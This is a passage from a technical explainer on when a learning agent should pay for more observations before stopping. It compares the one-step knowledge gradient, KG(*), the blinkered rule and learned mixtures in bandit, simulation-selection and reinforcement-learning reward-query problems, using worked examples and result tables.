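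These are average values, calculated before the agent sees any results. Even when the curve has no slow start, particular results can make the next observation more valuable than the previous one. Wang and Powell prove that this can happen with any independent normal beliefs and any amount of noise. For example, a poor reward can put one arm behind, so observing it again has little one-step value. A good reward can then bring it level, which makes the next observation much more valuable. One of their two performance guarantees for the knowledge gradient assumes that such increases don't occur. The other makes the weaker assumption that, on average over all possible results, an observation never becomes more valuable when the agent has made others first.

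### Splitting a limited budget

Observations of different arms can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the agent in the main example is equally uncertain about both arms, with a belief standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 5 for each, and the estimated gap is still 1. Twenty-five observations of either arm alone are worth 0.025 per later step. Twenty-five observations of each are worth 0.083, more than three times as much, because changes in both estimates can combine to close the gap. Spending all 50 observations on one arm would be worth only 0.044.

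Frazier and Powell find that an agent with many arms often does better by ignoring some of them completely, even when it has no reason to think they are worse than the others. Powell and Ryzhov reproduce their calculation for an agent that has the same beliefs about each of 50 arms and can make 50 observations. The agent picks some number of arms, divides the observations equally among them, and then chooses the arm with the highest estimate.

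When the noise variance is half the variance of the agent's beliefs, the best plan is to observe every arm once. The expected gain, measured in standard deviations of the initial belief, is 1.84, against 1.37 for an agent that concentrates on eight arms. When the noise variance is 16 times the belief variance, concentrating is better. Choosing eight arms at random and observing each about six times gains 0.75, while observing all 50 once gains 0.55. A single reward now moves an estimate only 1/17 of the way towards the observed value, so the arm with the highest estimate after one round is probably there by luck. Using every observation on one arm gains about 0.35.

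Powell and Ryzhov suggest that this is one reason people narrow down their options by superficial cues, such as a well-known brand or an athlete's height. They don't test the suggestion, but the calculation shows that even arbitrarily cutting 50 options to eight can help when each observation is very noisy.

The knowledge gradient at first makes the agent spread its observations across arms. All 50 arms begin with the same score. Whether the first reward is good or bad, every untouched arm then scores higher than the observed one, because the agent is more uncertain about the untouched arm and the gap that arm must overcome is no larger. The agent therefore observes a new arm next, even if observing each of a few arms six times would have been better.

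### Valuing a query by its best average

Frazier and Powell propose a different score, called KG(*). For each arm, the agent finds the number of observations n that maximizes the average value per observation, g(n)/n, and uses that maximum as the arm's score. If the first observation is the most valuable, the best n is 1 and the score equals the ordinary knowledge gradient.

In the main example the best n is 26. Each observation then averages about 0.00101 per later step, or roughly 10 units over the horizon, against a cost of 2. An agent using this score therefore queries, while one using the ordinary knowledge gradient compares 0.00006 with the same cost and does not query.

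The agent uses the average only to choose its next experiment and then recalculates, as *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* explains, so it isn't committed to making all 26 observations. Suppose the first 26 rewards average 0, the agent's original estimate. The agent still estimates that the unknown arm is 1 unit behind, but is now more certain of that estimate. The best average falls to about 0.00009 per step, or 0.9 units over the rest of the horizon, and the agent stops querying. Better results would have narrowed the gap and could have justified more queries.

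The 26 is therefore a poor estimate of how many observations the agent should buy in total, and the best fixed batch at this horizon is more than three times as large. The 26 is much more useful for deciding whether to start buying. The batch with the highest average value is almost exactly the one that breaks even at the shortest horizon, so if that batch isn't worth buying, hardly any other will be.

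Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation*, tested a stopping rule based on this idea. In their problem, an analyst chooses between a known option and an uncertain one, and can pay 1 unit for each noisy simulation result. Only the final choice earns a reward, so observing has no opportunity cost. The one-step rule stops when the next observation is worth less than its price, while the KG(*) rule stops when no batch of any size is worth its price. They tested each rule on a million randomly generated problems.

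The two options began with equal estimates, and the noise was ten times the standard deviation of the belief:

| Stopping rule | Average number of observations | Average reward after payments | Loss compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 10.5 | 1,474 | 57% |
| KG(*) | 136.5 | 3,219 | 5.5% |
| Approximate optimum | 321.9 | 3,405 | – |

The estimates started out equal, so the one-step rule had no trouble beginning to observe. It failed later, once the results had separated the estimates and one more observation seemed unlikely to reverse their order. Large noise caused most of the loss. When the noise equalled the standard deviation of the belief, the one-step rule lost only 2.5% and KG(*) only 0.15%.

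KG(*) still stopped too soon, after fewer than half the optimal number of observations. It assumes that each batch must be completed, although the analyst can stop partway through if early results are decisive. The option to stop early makes continuing more attractive. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* attributes the better performance of its own procedures mainly to accounting for this option.

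KG(*) is also limited because it evaluates only one arm at a time. With 50 identical arms, it makes the same first two choices as the ordinary knowledge gradient, so it starts by spreading its observations. Chick and Frazier also tested a stopping rule that evaluates batches of observations divided among several options. With 20 uncertain options and noise equal to the standard deviation of the beliefs, KG(*) earned 184,973 units on average, and the best procedure using the other rule earned 185,736. The difference was only 0.4%, but it grew with the number of options.

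A more serious problem arises when the agent can't afford the whole batch on which the score is based. Suppose it can afford only five queries in the main example. KG(*) values each at 0.00101 per later step, or about 0.005 for all five. Five observations are together worth only 0.00096, less than a fifth of that. The average is high mostly because it includes observations that the agent will never make.

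This can lead the agent to query the wrong arm. For example, the agent might be limited to three queries and have a second unknown arm, also with an estimate of 0. The belief about this arm has a standard deviation of 0.41, and its rewards have no noise, so one query reveals its exact average and is worth 0.00099 per later step. The noisy arm has a slightly higher KG(*) score of 0.00101, so the agent queries it first, even though all three queries on it would be worth only 0.0001, about a tenth as much as a single query on the second arm.

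Powell and Ryzhov's tunable lookahead avoids this by using the same number of observations for every arm instead of the best n for each. The agent calculates the value of observing each arm that many times and queries the arm with the highest value. With the number set to three, the agent correctly starts with the noiseless arm. Powell and Ryzhov choose the number by testing different ones in simulations with the same budget as the real problem.

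The simulation needs realistic assumptions about the rewards, and a laboratory can't repeat its real experiments hundreds of times to find the best setting. The ordinary knowledge gradient needs no tuning, and *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* lists this among the method's main advantages.

A fixed number of observations can also be right at one stage and wrong at another. Chick and Frazier compared stopping rules that always consider a batch of 1, 10 or 100 observations, and none was consistently the most willing to continue. A large batch can move the estimate across a gap so wide that one observation looks worthless. But when the agent already knows an arm's average fairly well, a small batch may be worth its price while a batch of 100 costs more than the agent could gain from it.

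## When the rule buys one observation and then stops

A one-step rule that buys a first observation can still stop far too soon, as it did in Chick and Frazier's tests. Hay and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. One arm has a known mean reward of 1/2. The other succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely.

The agent buys observations first and then chooses one arm to use. Suppose it will use that arm 1,000 times and each observation costs 1. Observing doesn't take up any of the 1,000 uses, so the one-step rule multiplies the knowledge gradient by the full 1,000.

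A success is twice as likely when the unknown arm's rate is 2/3 as when it is 1/3, and a failure is half as likely. Each success therefore doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. The agent's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, so 40 successes and 39 failures lead to the same belief as a single success.

The agent's estimate for the unknown arm begins at 1/2. One success makes the odds 2 to 1 and raises the estimate to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, which is 1/18 better than the known arm. One failure lowers the estimate to 4/9, and the agent would then use the known arm. The two results are equally likely, so the first observation is worth 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/36 per use. Over 1,000 uses that is 27.8 units, or 26.8 after paying for the observation, so the agent buys it.

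If the first result is a success, a second success would raise the estimate to 3/5, and the agent would keep the arm it already prefers. A failure would return the estimate to 1/2, level with the known arm, so switching would gain nothing. If the first result is a failure, a second observation can at most raise the estimate back to 1/2. In both cases the second observation has a one-step value of zero, so the agent stops with a one in three chance of having chosen the wrong arm.

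More uses don't help. Even with a million uses, the agent would still buy only one observation and would fall more than 55,000 units short of the best plan.

### What continuing is worth

The best plan keeps observing until successes and failures differ by a fixed number k. The odds that the agent is right are then 2^k to 1, a probability of 2^k/(2^k + 1). The probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong is e = (2^k − 1)/(2^k + 1).

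Half the time, successes outnumber failures at the end, and the estimate for the unknown arm is then 1/2 + e/6. Otherwise, the agent returns to the known arm. The expected gain is therefore e/12 per use.

The average number of observations comes from how fast the difference grows. Each observation moves it by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average in the correct direction. When the agent stops, the difference is k in the correct direction or k in the wrong one, which averages to k × e. Getting there takes 3ke observations on average. At a price of 1:

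net gain = e × (1,000/12 − 3k)

| Difference at which the agent stops, k | Average number of observations | Chance of choosing the wrong arm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-step rule) | 1 | 33% | 26.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 20% | 46.4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 11% | 57.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 6% | 62.9 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 3% | 64.2 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 1.5% | 63.3 |

Perfect information is worth 1,000/12, or 83.3 units. The best plan stops at a difference of 5 and earns 77% of that, while the one-step rule earns 32%. An agent that looks two observations ahead stops at a difference of 2, because two more results could at most restore the tie. One that looks three ahead stops at a difference of 3.

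Part of the best plan's advantage comes from deciding whether to continue as the results arrive. The best fixed-size batch has 17 observations and nets 53.8 units. The plan that stops at a difference of 5 buys fewer observations on average and nets 10 units more, because it stops early when the results agree and continues when they conflict.

From a tie, the next two results cancel with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which is too low), returning the agent to exactly where it started, so there is no limit on how many observations the best plan might buy. About one time in 5,500 it buys more than 83, spending more on the decision than perfect information would have been worth at the outset. Continuing from a tie is still correct, because the earlier payments are already spent and a tie is still worth 64.2 units to an agent that continues.

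### An error in one direction

Hay and colleagues prove that if the one-step rule buys an observation in some situation, the optimal rule also buys one. One plan available to the optimal agent is to buy one observation and then choose, so if that plan beats choosing now, the best plan does too.

When observations come before the choice, the one-step rule's only possible mistake about whether to continue is to stop too soon. With a single unknown arm, it never stops later than the optimal rule, whatever the results. The proof does not cover which arm to observe, and it assumes that the agent's beliefs are right. An agent that is too uncertain about an arm can overpay for observations under any of these rules.

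The same one-sided error appears in a model of search engine use. In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), a person inspects results one at a time, at a cost, and stops when the best one so far stands out by a large enough margin. The one-step rule never requires a margin larger than the optimal one, so a person who follows it may stop too early.

### When stopping is right

*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) splits the value of one more observation into a net gain and an option value. The net gain is what the observation adds if the agent stops right afterwards, minus the observation's price. The option value is what the agent expects to gain from being able to continue. A one-step rule counts only the net gain.

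After one success in the example, the one-step net gain of another observation is 0 − 1 = −1. But that observation has a 4/9 probability of being a failure, which would return the agent to a tie. At a tie, even the one-step rule would buy another observation, for a net gain of 26.8 units. This possibility is worth 4/9 × 26.8 = 11.9 units, so after subtracting the cost of 1, buying is better than stopping by at least 10.9 units. If the agent then follows the best plan, the option value is 38.4 and the advantage of continuing is 37.4.

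A higher price lowers both the option value and the net gain. Above about 8.5 per observation, the possibility of returning to a tie no longer justifies a second purchase. The first purchase remains worthwhile up to 27.8, so between those two prices the right plan is to buy one observation and then stop.

Hay and colleagues give a general condition under which the one-step rule is right to stop. Stopping now is optimal if the rule would also stop in every situation the agent could reach by making further observations. This is because the expected gain from a longer plan is the sum of what each observation contributes. If no observation is worth its price when the agent buys it, the plan can't be worth its total price.

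The condition doesn't hold after one success in the example, because a failure would then lead to a tie, where the one-step rule would buy. It also doesn't hold at a price of 10, even though stopping is correct there. The condition is therefore sufficient for a stop to be correct, but not necessary. Textbooks on optimal stopping call problems that satisfy this condition monotone, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the classical result that looking one stage ahead is optimal in them.

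One important problem that meets the condition is the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in 1979 and Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*. Each option is a closed box with an unknown value. Opening a box costs money and reveals its value exactly. The values are independent, and when the agent stops, it takes the best value it has found. The one-step rule stops when no closed box is expected to improve on that value by more than the cost of opening it.

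The best value found never falls as the agent opens boxes, so the expected improvement from each remaining box never grows. Once every box fails the test, no later result can make one pass. The stopping rule is therefore optimal if the agent also opens the boxes in the right order. This argument fails when observations are noisy, because a second observation of the same option can reverse the conclusion drawn from the first.

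Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) state the condition more loosely in *Learning to select computations*, writing that the one-step rule is optimal when each additional observation improves the decision by less than the one before. This is correct if the improvements shrink after every possible result, but shrinking on average is not enough. In Chick and Frazier's test with very noisy results, each additional observation in a batch was worth less than the last from the start, and the one-step rule still stopped far too soon.

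Vu and colleagues measured how often one-step rules stop too early in a practical problem, choosing settings for training a machine-learning model. Their agent trains one candidate model at a time in short increments, pays a fixed price for each increment, and finally takes the best score seen. An increment that doesn't improve the best score by enough to cover its price can still be worth buying if it leads to a better increment later or shows that the agent should train a different candidate.

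They took situations in which the one-step rule had stopped, reduced each to three candidates with two increments left, and solved these small problems exactly. Stopping was optimal in 72.5% of the 840 cases, and in 89.8% it lost less than the price of one increment. The rule was right in 84% of cases at the two highest of the seven prices and in 68% at the lower prices. Removing candidates and increments also removes reasons to continue, so these percentages probably overstate how well the rule does.

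The researchers then corrected the rule. Whenever the original rule would stop, the corrected version checks whether it would be profitable to buy one more increment, and then a second only if the first makes that worthwhile. This calculation gave 10.9 in the example. An ideal version of this correction recovered 99.2% of the lost value in the small problems.

On real training records the benefit was much less clear. Across 21 combinations of benchmark and price, the correction significantly improved the result in two and significantly worsened it in three. The correction is certain to help only if the agent's model of how scores improve is accurate. If the model predicts later gains that don't arrive, a rule that counts them will pay for increments that a one-step rule would not.

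### A limit on the number of observations

Hay and colleagues also use their condition to limit how many observations an optimal agent can buy. Suppose the known arm has a mean reward of λ and the agent's belief about the other arm starts at Beta(1, 1). After n observations, one more raises the expected reward per use by at most:

λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3)

The maximum occurs when the arms are tied. A success then has probability λ and raises the estimate by (1 − λ)/(n + 3), and multiplying these gives the formula.

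With λ = 1/2, 1,000 uses and a price of 1, the next observation is worth at most 250/(n + 3) units, which is no more than the price once n reaches 247. Because the number of observations, n, can only grow, the one-step rule would also stop in every situation the agent could reach from there, so stopping is optimal. The best plan therefore never buys more than 247 observations.

The arm with a success rate of 1/3 or 2/3 has no such limit, because its rate can't be close to 1/2 and a tie after 1,000 observations leaves the agent with the same belief as at the start. Under a Beta belief, 500 successes and 500 failures would be strong evidence that the rate is close to 1/2, so the agent would have little left to gain.

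The limit also makes the exact plan easy to compute when there is one unknown arm. A program can start from situations with the maximum number of observations, where the agent should stop, and work backwards. The number of situations grows as the square of the limit, so halving the price of an observation roughly quadruples the computation.

### Looking ahead along one arm

The full calculation is much larger when several arms are unknown, so Hay and colleagues propose the "blinkered" rule. For each arm, the agent calculates what it could gain if all its later observations had to be of that arm, with the freedom to plan any number of them and stop at any time. It then observes the arm with the highest net value, or stops if no arm is worth observing.

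While it examines one arm, the agent treats the best estimate among the others as a known reward. This turns a problem with 25 arms into 25 separate problems, each with one known and one unknown arm. If the agent starts with the same belief about every arm, one set of precomputed solutions works for all of them. Hay and colleagues solved this two-arm problem for 129 values of the known reward and interpolated between them. The method requires that observing one arm reveals nothing about the others.

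The blinkered rule values a purchase at least as highly as the one-step rule does and never above its true value. With one unknown arm it is optimal, so in the 1/3-or-2/3 example it keeps buying observations until the difference reaches 5. It can still undervalue observations when the agent needs to learn about two arms together.

The researchers tested the blinkered rule on problems with 25 success-or-failure arms, each with a Beta(1, 1) prior. The agent could observe as often as it liked at a fixed price and then used one arm once. They varied the price widely, ran 1,000 trials and included the payments in the regret. The blinkered rule had significantly lower regret than every other method. The one-step rule's regret levelled off as the price fell, because it soon reached a point where no single observation could change its choice.

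The one-step agent tries a new arm each time until it sees a success. It then stops, because one more result could only create a tie, as with the coins that Madani and colleagues studied.

The agent therefore takes the first arm that succeeds, after two observations on average. That arm's success rate averages 2/3, while the best of 25 arms averages 25/26, or about 0.96. The agent loses about 0.29 per use even if further observations cost almost nothing.

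UCB1, a standard optimistic bandit algorithm, did worse in the test than the blinkered rule, even after the researchers gave it a good stopping rule. UCB1 is designed for problems in which every trial earns a reward, so it tries options with low estimates too rarely when trials are only for learning and a poor result does no harm.

Hay and colleagues also applied the idea to the board game Go, where a program simulates many games before it chooses a move. The program had no reliable prior for the moves, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on the value of a whole series of further simulations of one move. The program stopped simulating when this limit per simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board with 10,000 simulations allotted to each move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. The researchers changed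 both how the program chose simulations and when it stopped, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stopping rule.

### Learning how much the future is worth

Callaway and colleagues avoid planning future observations explicitly. The gain from the best sequence of observations lies between two values that are easier to calculate: the one-step value, calculated as if the agent will stop after one observation, and the value of perfect information, calculated as if the agent will learn everything. Their method scores an observation by a weighted average of these values, minus a multiple of the observation's price. When there are several arms, the average also includes the value of perfect information about only the arm under consideration.

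The method learns the weights by trying different ones in simulated problems and keeping those that earn the most. The multiple of the price must be at least 1 because getting close to perfect information usually takes more than one payment.

In one test, the agent could buy up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question before answering. It earned 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the optimum at every price. At prices where the optimal agent bought more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36%.

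The researchers also calculated the exact value of continuing and looked for the weights that predicted it best. At a price of 0.001, the weight was 0.76 on perfect information and 0.46 on the one-step value. At a price of 0.1, where the agent could justify at most one purchase, the weight on perfect information was zero and the best predictor was the one-step value minus the price.

They then used the same kind of problem as Hay and colleagues, with two to five success-or-failure arms and up to 24 observations. The table gives the average reward after payments, over prices from 0.0001 to 0.1.

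| Rule | Average reward after payments |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 |
| One-step | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 |
| Always observe as much as possible | 0.20 |

The deep Q-network, a general reinforcement-learning method, had to learn when to stop from experience, without calculating the value of information. After training on more than 200,000 simulated problems, it still did slightly worse than the one-step rule. The learned mixture needed less than a fifth as many training problems. It beat the one-step rule at prices below 0.03 and was indistinguishable from the optimum at prices above 0.01.

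These results suggest that a rough allowance for later observations recovers most of what a one-step rule loses. The blinkered rule performed slightly better than the mixture at the lowest prices and required no training, but the mixture also applies when an observation affects several options, which the original blinkered rule doesn't allow.

A program that learns when to stop can also stop too early. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) trains a program to choose experiments and decide when to stop. The ideal program stops when the reward for stopping now is at least as high as the expected value of continuing. But the value of continuing depends on how well the program chooses later experiments, and early in training it chooses them badly. Simple training methods can therefore get stuck with a program that stops early and never learns the value of continuing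 with better experiments.

### Choosing among simulated systems

Businesses face the same decision when they use computer simulations to compare designs, such as factory layouts. Each run takes time and gives a noisy estimate of how well a design would perform. Older methods kept adding runs until the results met a statistical standard, regardless of how long the runs took or how much was at stake.

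Peter Frazier and Warren Powell introduced the one-step stopping rule for this problem in 2008. Chick and Frazier report that the rule, combined with the knowledge gradient to choose which design to simulate, did better in several tests than the best earlier combinations.

Chick and Frazier instead value the option to continue, which is the right to buy a run, look at the result and then decide whether to buy another. They first solve the problem for one uncertain system and a known alternative with reward m. They treat the agent's changing estimate as a continuous random path, so they can use the heat equation to calculate the best stopping points. This approximation slightly overstates the value of continuing because it allows the agent to stop partway through a run.

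They then rescale the problem so that the price and the noise both equal 1 and the known reward is 0. One numerical solution covers every case. Let w be the standard deviation of the noise, and let t be the number of runs so far plus the number that the agent's initial belief is worth. The agent continues as long as its estimate is within this distance of m:

c^(1/3) × w^(2/3) × b(w^(2/3)/(c^(2/3) × t))

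Here b is a fixed curve, which Chick and Frazier calculated once and approximated with a simple formula. The agent stops above the upper boundary because the uncertain system is almost certainly better, and below the lower boundary because it is almost certainly worse. The boundaries move closer together as evidence accumulates, since a well-supported estimate is unlikely to change much.

Hay and colleagues prove a related result for any number of arms. If the agent adds an option with a known reward, further observation is worthwhile exactly when that reward lies within a single interval. Observing is not worthwhile if the known option is far better or far worse than the alternatives.

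The one-step rule has boundaries of the same kind, but they can be much too narrow. In the test with very noisy results, the standard deviation was 100,000 for the noise and 10,000 for the initial belief, and each run cost 1. After ten runs, the knowledge gradient formula makes the agent stop if the two estimates are more than about 2,400 apart. The standard deviation of its belief is then still about 9,500, so the rejected option has a 40% chance of being better. A batch of 150 more runs would be worth its cost at any gap up to about 11,900, and the optimal boundary is wider than that.

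This is why the one-step rule stopped so early in that test. The best fixed-size batch, about 375 runs, would have earned 3,170 units, more than twice as much as the one-step rule. Being able to stop partway through would have added only another 235 units, so most of the one-step rule's loss came from evaluating each run on its own instead of several together.

When the noise is no larger than the initial uncertainty, the one-step rule does much better. Chick and Frazier attribute this to the shape of the boundaries. The one-step boundary is furthest from the optimal one when the agent's evidence is equivalent to about 80 to 3,000 runs. An agent that starts with a vague belief often gets a decisive result before it reaches that range, while an agent whose initial belief is already equivalent to 100 runs starts inside it.

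Chick and Frazier could not solve the problem exactly when there were several uncertain systems. Their best rule continues if some batch of runs, divided among the systems, appears to be worth its price. The agent then makes just one run and recalculates. They compared this rule with the one-step rule on a million random problems for each number of systems, with noise equal to the initial uncertainty and a price of 1 per run.

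| Uncertain systems | One-step rule | Best batch fixed in advance | Best adaptive procedure | Perfect information at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65,728 | 67,582 | 67,792 | 68,104 |
| 5 | 111,810 | 115,855 | 116,425 | 116,970 |
| 20 | 177,983 | 183,284 | 185,736 | 186,748 |

The figures are average rewards minus the cost of the runs. With 20 systems, the one-step rule bought 46 runs on average and the best procedure bought 449. The extra 403 runs cost 403 units and reduced the average loss due to choosing the wrong system from 8,719 units to 562.

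The one-step rule even did worse than a batch fixed in advance, where results aren't used until every run is finished. With 20 systems, that batch used 2,800 runs, about 60 times as many as the one-step rule, and still earned 5,301 units more. Each run cost so little compared with the differences between systems that buying far too many runs lost less than buying too few.

In a later paper, *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures*, Chick and Frazier turn the exact solution for one uncertain system into rules for several. They report that these rules outperformed every earlier procedure they knew of.

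## When the rewards that matter are spread along a path

In most reinforcement learning tasks, the agent moves through a series of situations, called states, and collects a reward for the action it takes in each. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the horizon H now counts episodes. The agent chooses between whole routes, so the value of observing one reward depends on which other rewards lie along the same route.

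Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small environments. In Late Fork, the agent walks along a corridor with one available action at each step, then chooses between two actions at the end. In Early Fork, the choice comes first, and each option leads into its own corridor. In both environments, the agent knows the map but none of the rewards.

In Late Fork, only the two rewards at the fork are worth querying. If the corridor yields U in total and the two final actions yield A and B, the agent compares U + A with U + B, and U cancels. With a four-step corridor, four of the six unknown rewards are therefore never worth querying. In Early Fork, the two five-step routes share no steps, so nothing cancels and all ten rewards affect the choice.

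Krueger and colleagues call states like those in the corridor unavoidable, and give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. "Exactly once" matters because if an agent must pass through a state but can choose how long to stay there, the reward for staying does affect its choice. The argument also depends on the rewards being unrelated. If a high reward in the corridor made a high reward at one branch of the fork more likely, the corridor reward could be worth paying to see.

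An agent that doesn't know how its actions move it between states can learn this without paying, because it always sees which state it reaches and pays only to see rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best plan is sometimes to learn these transitions first and query rewards afterwards, when the agent knows which rewards matter.

### Two rewards that are worthless alone

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes in each episode. One gives a known total reward of 1.5. The other has two steps with unknown rewards, each fixed at either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The unknown route gives a total reward of 1 on average, so the known route looks better.

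If the agent learns that the first reward is 1, its estimate for the unknown route rises to 1.5, which only ties the known route. If it learns that the first reward is 0, the estimate falls to 0.5. Neither result gives it a reason to switch, so observing the first reward alone is worth nothing, and the same is true of the second. But with probability 1/4 both rewards are 1, and the unknown route yields 2, which is 0.5 more than the known route. Learning both is therefore worth 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125 in every later episode.

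The Beta(1, 2) arm also needed two good results, but there each observation was a noisy sample. Here one query reveals a reward exactly and still has a one-step value of zero. For the Beta(1, 2) arm, comparing the one-step value with the value of perfect information exposed the problem. Here that comparison works only if the agent calculates the value of perfect information for the whole route, because both values are zero for either reward alone.

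With 101 episodes and a query cost of 1, a good plan is to take the unknown route once, query the first reward, and query the second only if the first was 1. The agent then commits to the better route.

| First reward | Second reward | Probability | Payments | Average gain over never querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not queried | 1/2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 48.5 |

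The plan gains 100 × 0.125 = 12.5 units in later episodes. It gives up 0.5 by taking the worse-looking route once and pays for 1.5 queries on average, so at a price of 1 per query it nets 10.5 units. It breaks even at H = 5 + 12c, which is 17 episodes at that price. Over 101 episodes, it is worthwhile at any price below 8.

The one-step rule can go wrong even when the known route doesn't yield exactly 1.5. Even if the rule assumes that a query reveals a reward exactly and multiplies the gain by the 100 later episodes, it rejects the first query whenever the known route yields more than about 1.47. The two-query plan remains worthwhile until the known route yields about 1.90.

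As with the Beta(1, b) arms, any fixed lookahead can be too short. If the unknown route has five such rewards and the known route yields 4.5, an agent that considers up to four queries finds no benefit in querying, because even four 1s would only tie the two routes. Yet a plan that queries each reward in turn and stops at the first 0 makes fewer than two queries on average, and at a price of 1 per query it breaks even after 253 episodes.

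Grouping the observations changes the decision, as it did with the clinic's averages of 25 rewards. If a person offered to report the total reward for the whole two-step route at a price of 2, a one-step rule would value the report at 12.5 units and buy it.

### How a worthless observation makes another one valuable

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that if no outcome of one observation can change the agent's decision (ties again don't count), making that observation never lowers the expected value of another and may raise it. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. In the example, observing the second reward is worth 0 at the outset. Once the agent has seen the first reward, observing the second is worth 0.25 per episode if the first was 1 and nothing if it was 0, or 0.125 on average.

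The effect doesn't require both observations to be worthless alone. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action and two risky ones, each of which suits a different state of the world. One source helps to identify the first state but has no value by itself because it can't change the choice. A second source, which helps to identify the other state, is worth 3/44 by itself and 15/176 after the first, a rise of 25%. The first source usually makes the first state less likely, so the agent's remaining uncertainty is mostly about the distinction that the second source can settle.

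The theorem does not guarantee a rise. An unavoidable reward can't change the decision either, and if it is unrelated to the others, observing it adds nothing to their value. As with the bandit arms, a reward with an observation value of zero could be useless to observe, or it could be one of two rewards that are worth observing together.

Repeating the one-step choice doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models a community of short-lived agents who take turns choosing a source of information to predict an unknown quantity. Depending on how the sources are related, the community either eventually learns as fast as possible or gets stuck using inferior sources. No agent lives long enough to benefit from an observation that would mainly help its successors.

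### Greedy and omniscient value

Krueger and colleagues propose two ways to estimate what a single reward is worth in a task with several steps. Both compare an informed agent with an ignorant one and average the difference in their returns over the environments that the agent considers possible.

- Greedy value supposes that only this reward becomes known. The ignorant agent has the current beliefs, and the informed agent has the same beliefs plus exact knowledge of this reward.
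- Omniscient value supposes that all the other rewards are known already. The ignorant agent lacks only this reward, and the informed agent knows everything.

Greedy value assumes the agent will learn the reward exactly, so it avoids the earlier problem of shrinking when individual observations are noisy. But it still assumes the agent will learn nothing more after each reward.

In the example, the greedy value of observing each reward is 0. The omniscient value assumes the agent already knows the other reward. If that reward is 0, the unknown route can't beat the other one, so observing the last reward is worth nothing. If it is 1, the routes are tied and observing the last reward is worth 0.25. The average is 0.125 for each reward, so the two omniscient values add up to 0.25, twice the true value of observing both. On the five-step route, adding the omniscient values would give five times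 the true value.

Omniscient value can also be the one that misses everything. The table changes only what the known route pays:

| Known route pays | Greedy value of each reward | Omniscient value of each reward | Value of knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the agent should take the unknown route if either reward is 1 and can ignore it otherwise. Seeing one reward is enough to choose well, because the route gives a total reward of at least 1 if that reward is 1 and at most 1 if it is 0. Seeing the second reward adds nothing, so an agent that assumes it will learn the other reward anyway concludes that neither is worth observing. This fits the converse that Shah and colleagues prove, that one observation can reduce the value of another only if it could change the decision.

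In each row, the greedy and omniscient values add up to the true value of the pair. This holds for any two symmetric rewards, because the omniscient value of the second is what it adds once the agent knows the first. With three or more unknown rewards, neither estimate covers the cases in which the agent knows some but not all of the others.

Krueger and colleagues turn either estimate into a number of queries:

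N = k × E × VOI / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the greedy or omniscient value, and k sets how readily the agent queries. With 100 episodes left, k = 1 and a price of 1, the agent in the original example can query each reward 12.5 times under the omniscient estimate and not at all under the greedy one. These rewards have no noise, so an agent that recalculates after each episode would stop after querying each reward once. But at k = 1 the agent can spend the entire estimated gain on queries. Hay and colleagues derived a similar ratio as an upper limit on the average number of observations, so using it as a target is likely to lead to overspending.

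As Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, the formula also leaves out the opportunity cost of reaching a state. A query may fail, too. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes tests in which a paid request reveals the reward as little as 5% of the time, so each successful observation costs 20 times as much on average.

### The chain, the long-Y and the grid

Krueger and colleagues tested these estimates in three environments. The first was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The second, called the long-Y, also had length ten and resembled Late Fork in that most of its states were unavoidable and only the last two were worth querying. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The agent had 4,096 episodes, and each query cost either 1 or 10.

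The agent started with an independent normal belief about each reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its reward observations had noise with the same standard deviation. It planned by Thompson sampling, drawing one sample of the whole environment per episode, and a separate rule decided when to query.

Under the simplest rules, the agent queried every action in every state up to 25 times, or stopped when its total queries reached an equivalent cap. Krueger and colleagues had tuned the 25 by hand in earlier experiments, which a real user generally couldn't do. Under another family of rules, called simulated query rollouts, the agent simulated environments drawn from its beliefs, tried different numbers of queries per action, and chose the number that earned the most. A version that needed less computation assumed that the agent could see the rewards without travelling to them, and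 the agent could rerun it before every episode to adjust the number of queries to the time left.

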